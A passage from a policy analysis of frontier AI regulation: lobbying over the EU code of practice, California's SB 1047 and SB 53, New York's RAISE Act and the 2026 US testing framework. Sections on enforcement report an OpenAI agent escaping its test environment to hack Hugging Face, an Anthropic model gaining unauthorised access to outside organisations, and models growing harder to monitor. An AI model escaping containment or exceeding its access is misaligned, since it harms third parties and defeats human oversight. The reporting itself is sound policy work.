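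A company that does not sign the code has to show that its own methods are adequate. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that this takes much more work, because the company must prove its methods are as effective as the code's. Nemitz is a retired Commission official, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit.

If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could set the rules itself, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS in early 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission could adopt the code without the companies' signatures, and even make it stricter. On paper, these powers resembled the eSafety Commissioner's power to replace a weak Australian code.

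### Who took part in the drafting

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and held the opening meeting on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined, including model developers, companies that build on their models, copyright owners such as authors and publishers, civil society groups and academics. The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The experts, rather than the regulated companies, wrote the drafts, whereas the platforms had written the 2018 disinformation code themselves.

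The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants normally had two weeks to send written comments. They had until 15 January to comment on the second draft, but that period included Christmas. The Act required a code by 2 May. The experts published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began.

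Companies were a minority of the participants. CSIS put industry's share at roughly 20% and warned the drafters about this "clear disproportion". In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

But the Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly for them. The first took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft, and the Commission had scheduled a fourth by the end of March. Developers could therefore talk directly with the people writing the text before and between drafts, which most other participants could not do.

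Written responses fell as the process went on. The Commission's files contain about 354 feedback forms on the first draft. For the second and third drafts, the Commission used a general form and a separate one on risk assessment. Between those drafts, general responses fell from about 229 to 158 and risk assessment responses from about 150 to 107, each a drop of around 30%. It is unclear from these totals who stopped responding, and some participants may have been content with the text. Still, Wagner's theory that long technical disputes wear participants out would predict such a decline.

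### What changed between the drafts

Some clauses became weaker and others stricter, and a few moved in both directions.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text | Who wanted what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: companies must always assess it. Third draft: optional. | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, but decide for themselves whether one is systemic | Google and Microsoft wanted it optional, and rights groups wanted it compulsory |
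| Outside evaluation before release | Second draft: only in a limited set of cases | Required, with two exceptions | Several companies wanted less, and safety groups wanted it to be mandatory |
| Review of a company's safety framework | First draft: yearly. Second draft: every six months. | Yearly | Industry objected to duties that went beyond the Act |
| Training data bought or copied from others | Second draft: checks on copyright. Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. | No such duty | Google and Microsoft objected to the checks, and rightsholders wanted them |
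| Output that infringes copyright | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use | Rightsholders wanted firm duties |
| Details of training data | First draft: little more than the Act. Second draft: much more, including how the company acquired the rights. | A standard form, for officials to request | Rightsholders wanted more detail |

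The code's second draft relaxed the rules on outside evaluation in industry's favour, but the final text set a stricter default, as industry's critics wanted. Companies had feared that a compulsory assessment before release would amount to a licence. CSIS called the second draft's limits on it probably the most notable change in industry's favour. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk still wanted it to be mandatory, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Under the final text, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks before release. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. Both exceptions leave the company some room for judgement.

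The drafters also made many small concessions to companies in the second draft. CSIS notes that they replaced "signatories will" with "signatories commit to" in most places, to underline that the code was voluntary. They added that reporting an incident would not count as an admission of wrongdoing. That draft was twice as long as the first and set new targets for each measure, including one on staffing for safety research that CSIS thought only large companies could meet. That target could be a barrier to entry, although its chapter covered only the few companies with the most capable models.

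Under the final code, officials can see much more than the public can. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British policy institute Chatham House, records that civil society groups and academics had called for more public transparency. Even the Seoul commitments had asked companies to publish the framework itself.

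### The lobbying investigation

The most detailed account of how companies influenced the drafts is an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. They published it in April 2025, between the third draft and the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* relies on interviews with participants, several of them anonymous, and on confidential papers that companies sent to EU governments.

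Participants described very different experiences for developers and other organisations. The AI Office invited 15 American companies to the developers' workshops, nearly half of the developers on the list. Participants told the investigators that they never received the workshop minutes that officials had promised. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and officials usually took the ten most popular.

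Short notice made this worse for small organisations. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft came nearly a month late and without warning. A representative of European writers told the investigators that she wrote down the names she saw on screen to find possible allies, because the office had not given her a full list of participants. Officials held a dedicated workshop for civil society only after the third draft, and told attendees that only minor changes were possible.

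Small organisations were in the same position as the charity in the earlier example of a two-week deadline. Civil society groups took part and eventually received the drafts. Tripartism also requires that they hear what the companies told the drafters, and according to this account they did not.

The lobbying papers are the investigation's strongest evidence. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, and the experts made that change in the third draft. Both companies also objected that the copyright checks would force them to prove their innocence, and the third draft replaced several firm copyright duties with "reasonable efforts". The investigators concluded that the two competitors had coordinated, though a shared trade association or adviser could also explain the matching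 words.

This evidence comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than the evidence behind most accusations of capture. It includes a draft, a request from the industry and a later draft with the requested change. The test also requires that the change moved policy away from the public interest, which is best judged here against the Act itself. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told the Commission of their "great concern" about the weaker treatment of fundamental rights, which suggests that some legislators saw a departure from their law.

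There is a reasonable legal argument for taking discrimination off the code's compulsory list of risks. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. On that reading, the drafters corrected a mistake. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, so they could also have kept discrimination on the list. The argument is also less reassuring because the EU has postponed the Act's duties on software for hiring and credit, which are meant to cover the problem.

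Companies were not the only source of pressure on the drafters. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The Commission had also made "simplification" of its rules a general policy. The drafters may have given way to these pressures as well as to Google and Microsoft, and the published evidence does not distinguish their effects.

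EU copyright law applies to every company regardless of the code, so the code cannot make infringement legal. Rightsholders mainly lost a way to find out about infringement. An author who doesn't know which books a company used for training cannot easily complain. Companies also no longer have to check the datasets they get from others.

A member of the European Parliament has raised a separate mismatch between the code and the Act. The Act requires companies to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She later asked the Commission to clarify its guidance (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on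 guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

### The complaint about the consultants

The Commission also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Handling the comments may have given the consultants influence, because the few drafters could not easily read every response in full.

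Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had links to companies that the code would regulate. In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, whose main partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were members of CEPS, each paying €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

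The two campaign groups took the matter to the Ombudsman in 2025. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*), and complained that it had not responded to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). In a similar case in 2020, the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for choosing the investment company BlackRock to study banking rules on environmental and social risks, finding that officials had not adequately considered its conflicts of interest (Keating, *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*).

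The links do not prove that the consultants favoured anyone. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He thought the important questions were whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether officials had checked them. Nobody has published an example of a comment that the consultants left out or distorted. The complaint could not have changed the code directly, since the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

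### How the Commission and the companies replied

The Commission rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The second claim contradicts the Commission's own description of the process, which lists the developers' workshops as an addition to the plenary meetings. The Commission gave a better defence of the workshops at the time, when it said that the code was mainly addressed to the developers. That justifies holding them, but it doesn't justify withholding the minutes.

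The chairs presented the third draft as a more streamlined text that responded to comments on the second. Shortening the text was a reasonable goal, because participants on several sides had found the second draft hard to use. Outsiders can judge each cut by comparing the published drafts, but they cannot tell from them which comments persuaded the chairs.

Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious accusation about the last few weeks of drafting. They wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had met privately with a few leading American companies and had shown the latest draft only to them. Participants had sent their last comments in March, and the public saw nothing more until July. The final stage, when the experts settled the compromises on outside evaluation and copyright, was therefore the longest and least visible.

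Companies, meanwhile, complained that the code was too strict. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach." Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, agreed to sign but said the rules risked slowing down AI in Europe, according to Chatham House. In July 2025 European chief executives also asked for a pause in the AI Act. An industry that had written the code for itself would probably have complained less. Still, complaints from both sides do not prove that the code is balanced, because companies have reason to complain about any rule that costs them money.

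CSIS disagreed with Nemitz and Oueslati about how officials should respond to such complaints. CSIS argued that a code written "against" industry would have "no legitimacy", because companies could decline to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati thought officials had made signatures the measure of success, which let companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

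Events mostly support Nemitz and Oueslati. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. The third draft relaxed several duties in March, but Meta still refused in July. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach" would hold back the most advanced models in Europe. However, CSIS was right that a regulator depends on cooperation in practice, especially one with few staff.

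### Who signed

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code, along with about 20 smaller companies. Mistral's chief executive had been among those who asked for a pause. No Chinese developer was on the first list, which the European Commission published in August 2025. A year later the Commission said that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it.

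xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions as overreach. xAI still has to satisfy the Act on transparency and copyright, but must do so in its own way. The chapter it accepted contains the most demanding duties, so its choice fits what a participant told the campaign groups, that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright.

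The contrast with the disinformation code helps explain why most companies accepted the text. Platforms could drop their fact-checking commitments because no law required fact-checking. A model developer that leaves the code still has all its duties under the Act but loses a convenient way to show that it meets them. This gives companies a reason to stay regardless of their goodwill towards the EU, and the reason is strongest for those with the most compliance to demonstrate.

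### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It spent that year in private conversations with companies, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and still prefers as a first step. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

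Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it, and in serious cases have a model taken off the market. These powers give it most of the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, from conversation up to exclusion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He writes that the requests made clear the office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have signed the code or found another way to comply.

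Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they watch for misuse after release. It did not send the questions to some others because they had already been talking closely with it. Officials also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data or none, though the Act had required one since 2025. Some of those gaps may be lawful because developers have extra time to comply for older models. Even so, the first year suggests that an unenforced duty did not get developers to disclose the information.

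A company that ignores a request can face a second one and then a fine. Officials have decided company by company whether to ask informally or formally, and the public cannot see the answers. This arrangement allows for both the productive contact Braithwaite described among Australian inspectors and the leniency he and Grabosky feared.

### Two incidents that tested the law

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own) escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the code, which includes commitments on loss of control and cyberattacks.

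Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This is how a legal backstop to voluntary cooperation is supposed to work. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November officials also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

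Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as the first test of the rules, but the Act may not cover either incident. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both models were in tests, so some lawyers think the AI Office has no power here. The counterargument is that the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk extends to risks from a model's "development", and hacking somebody else's computers during development would seem to be such a risk. If the exemption prevails, the code could bind signatories only as a promise when a dangerous model first exists. The exemption is in the Act, so neither the code's drafters nor the companies in their workshops created this gap.

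The office's small size also limits it. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An office this small must rely heavily on what companies tell it, which exposes it to information capture even if its staff are determined to be strict. By October, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, was among the critics who thought enforcement too weak (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises his comments).

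The Commission has added some outside sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on the models to report suspected breaches. In November, The Future Society and other organisations asked EU leaders to go further and give the AI Office the means to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results.

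Outside evaluators could do some of that checking, since the code requires companies to use them. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for its income may go easy on it, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories paid them. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence, including financial independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, presented the office's views as provisional. By then, companies had been committed to using independent evaluators for more than a year without settled criteria for who counts as independent.

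## California's route from a vetoed bill to a frontier AI law

The experts who drafted the EU code were adding detail to a law that already bound the companies. California's experts had no such law to work from, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the proposed bill in September 2024. He asked three academics to lead an advisory group, and he signed a narrower law exactly a year after the veto.

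### The bill that failed

State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, protect it from theft, and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance. If a model killed people or damaged property, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

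The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August legislators made several of them, including a limit on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

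Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model while ignoring smaller models that might be as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But the law he signed a year later reserves its main duties for even larger companies, so his objection about model size does not explain the outcome well. His worry about burdening California's leading AI companies, which Michigan Public (2024) also reported, explains it better.

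### The working group

Newsom's three co-leads were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. All three have had ties to industry. Chayes had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft. Li co-founded the AI company World Labs, whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2024, she had publicly argued that SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability for misuse would hurt open-source developers. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, according to the author list of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting the new law into practice, though a later job is weak evidence about the advice he gave in 2025.

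The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It also thanked 24 outside reviewers, mostly academics, none listed with an AI company affiliation. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June and reports more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academics, industry and civil society. The group summarised these comments without naming who sent them, so outsiders can trace only the ones that organisations published themselves.

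Some of the group's changes between the draft and final version favored companies, while others favored stronger oversight. The group added a warning that compulsory disclosure might violate companies' free speech rights, and put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first. It also added material on whistleblowers who are not employees and on the risks of models that companies use only internally.

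Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that governments should use what companies know about their own models, since companies know the most, but that someone independent should check the companies' claims. They called outside risk assessment "essential" and recommended compulsory incident reports from developers. They said they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. Their eight principles omit liability and a shutdown duty, the two parts of SB 1047 that Li had criticised. The omission may reflect her view, or only a decision to focus on producing evidence.

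### How the second bill changed in two months

Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. On 9 July he expanded it to cover safety disclosures. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the working group's recommendations.

A week later the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter. It added yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. It also required companies to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee tightened the bill despite objections from technology companies. The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than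 $100 million in annual revenue, a figure it took from a proposal by Anthropic.

Legislators then weakened the bill twice, on 29 August and on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the cuts and says legislators made them "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed the audits, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and replaced public disclosure of companies' assessments of internal use with confidential summaries for the state's emergency services office.

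| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | The working group's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Penalties if a model caused serious harm | None for the harm itself | Not among its principles |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | None, but companies must describe any use of outside assessors | Outside assessment is essential |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No duty | Not among its principles |
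| Transparency | A published safety protocol, with the full text available to the attorney general | A published safety framework and a report on each new model, with no state right to read what companies black out | More public disclosure, with sensitive details going only to government |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Compulsory for developers, and narrow at first |
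| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law. No firm position on contractors. |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million for each violation | No amount suggested |

Wiener left liability and the shutdown duty out of the July version of the second bill, before negotiations on it began. The July committee added a weaker clause requiring companies only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the September committee's list of duties does not include it. The opponents of liability and the shutdown duty were therefore the companies that had fought SB 1047.

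The September cuts are harder to attribute to anyone. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Wiener held talks with TechNet. Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave technical help. When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

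Two of the losses clearly went against the working group's advice. Without the audits, the state would depend on insiders to reveal that a company had broken its own rules, an approach that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called more "trust" than "verify". Legislators also took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers, although the group had urged the state to keep its thresholds adaptable. The state's technology department now makes yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore.

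The whistleblower change is more mixed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for excluding many workers. But as the group had suggested, the law does protect safety staff who report a serious danger, even when no other law has been broken. An older California law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct.

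### Corrosion or compromise

Many critics see the two bills as a case of corrosive capture. KQED titled its article *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* describes a move from mandatory safety testing to disclosure after a year of intense lobbying, and adds that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to political groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

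The evidence on audits comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The state's own experts had said that outside assessment served the public, the July text required audits, industry opposed them, and an official document attributes their removal to that opposition. It is not known which companies asked for the cut or how much the governor's office wanted it for its own reasons. There was also a respectable argument against the audits, since several commenters on the draft report had pointed out that AI auditing lacked standards and experienced firms. But that is a reason to delay audits, and the July text already delayed them until 2030.

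Supporters of the compromise can reply that SB 1047 went through months of public committee hearings and produced no law. SB 53 made the safety frameworks promised at Seoul a legal duty for large developers and added mandatory incident reporting. The groups that sponsored SB 53 still supported the final text, so they presumably thought the public was better off with it. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, any capture here was therefore weak rather than strong.

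The bill does not look much like an entry barrier. Raising the revenue threshold spared smaller developers, and the San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of that revenue.

The two readings apply to different stages. The experts published a draft, took comments from several sides, and still recommended outside checks that companies disliked. The bill lost those checks later, during a few weeks of private negotiation, when the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to respond to the latest text. The quick expert process resisted industry pressure better than the hurried end of the ordinary legislative process, partly because the experts' report wasn't binding and so less was at stake.

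### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. There is little public evidence of how well companies comply, because incident and whistleblower reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summaries are not due until January 2027. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a company words its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

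The more serious test was the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face that summer. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. The bill's July text had required companies to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to property, but the September amendments limited the requirement to death and injury. The hack might have counted as damage to property, so the earlier wording might have required OpenAI to report it.

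California has since returned to several of the provisions it dropped. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent verification, auditors inside companies, and "kill switches", a requirement he had vetoed two years earlier. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws that prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813 lets the state approve verification organisations that companies may choose to hire. A company can cite such an audit if it is later sued, although the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. In December 2026 lawmakers proposed going further by placing independent auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

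This supports the argument that a weak law can lead to a stronger one, but the incidents probably did more than the first law's disclosures to revive the dropped provisions. *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer also helped write the 2025 report, still urges California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and Washington

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of a model, even if no one had yet been harmed. It allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. When California's law passed, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign New York's, and the San Francisco Public Press wrote that New York might have withstood the industry's lobbying better. Hochul signed the act in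 December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, and to bring much of the act into line with California's law. The act kept the 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027.

In both states, the governor's veto power gave opponents a second chance after the legislature had voted. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's compromise, with its limits, has become the American template.

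Companies have also tried to move the decision to Washington. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or international standards as complying with California's rules. SB 53 partly grants this by letting the emergency services office accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some state bills might violate the Constitution's limits on interfering with trade between states. Wiener replied that the technology industry had captured the Trump administration, and that the administration was rewarding its donors by trying to block state laws.

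Congress has so far hindered those attempts. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses names California's among the task force's targets. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

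A federal override would be corrosive if it removed state duties without replacing them, but not if the federal law were at least as strict. SB 53 contains a smaller override that attracted much less attention. One of the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules for frontier models.

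## The US testing framework and White House accord of 2026

President Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating frontier AI, but in 2026 his administration began examining the most capable models before their release, without a new law. Trump signed an executive order in June, officials wrote a testing framework that three large developers edited, and in September six companies signed a one-page safety accord. The order and the accord are public, but the framework, which contains the testing rules, is not.

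### An order that disclaims licensing

On 2 June, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order in which he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order concerns cybersecurity. It tells agencies to protect their own systems better and asks the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

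The executive order's section on frontier models gave 60 days, until 1 August, to the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies had to build a classified method for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

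Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on the agency's judgement of tests that the developer may not be allowed to see. A developer subject to California's law, by contrast, can check its own revenue to see whether the main duties apply.

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the order expressly states it does not create any licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form, but describes the classified tests and the review period as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

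Companies seem to have won a shorter review before Trump signed the order. In late May, he abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical order after inviting leading AI executives to the ceremony, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR compares the two versions in its memo *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had asked for 14. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

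Companies wanted the review cut from 90 days to 14, and the signed order cut it to 30, giving them 60 of the 76 days they sought. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* also describes the signed order as friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts. As with discrimination in the EU code, the evidence consists of a draft, a request and a changed text. It is harder to say that the change hurt the public. A longer review gives officials more time to find a dangerous ability, but it also delays tools that hospitals or banks could use to defend themselves. An outsider who doesn't know how long the classified tests take cannot tell whether 30 days is enough.

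OpenAI also released a blueprint in the same week as the order, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national one. House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a draft bill at the time. Companies were therefore trying to influence the possible statute as well as the executive order.

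### Anthropic withdraws its two strongest models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July after informal negotiation.

OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

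Ordinary licensing would give a company more protection than Anthropic had. Licensing laws usually set out the criteria, a time limit for the decision and a way to appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate its return to the market, and the next company in that position will have no published standard to rely on.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant in the framework that officials were writing. A developer could decline to submit a model for testing, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the government had a severe penalty and had shown it would use it. But it had published no list of milder penalties and no rule for what would trigger any penalty.

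### A framework that only some companies have seen

In late July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reviewed and edited a draft of the framework. The final seven-page document is dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. On 4 August, officials presented it at the White House to a group that included those three companies, Meta and Nvidia. The companies there agreed to the arrangement, which the administration said it did not plan to publish.

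Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together the contents from her own sources and other press reports:

- The framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if the models have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. Someone familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
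- A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release.
- Officials asked for models that are as close to launch as possible, and several parts of the administration will review them together.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company limits its own employees' use of it.
- A group of "trusted partners" gets early access to the most powerful models. The list of partners is not public.

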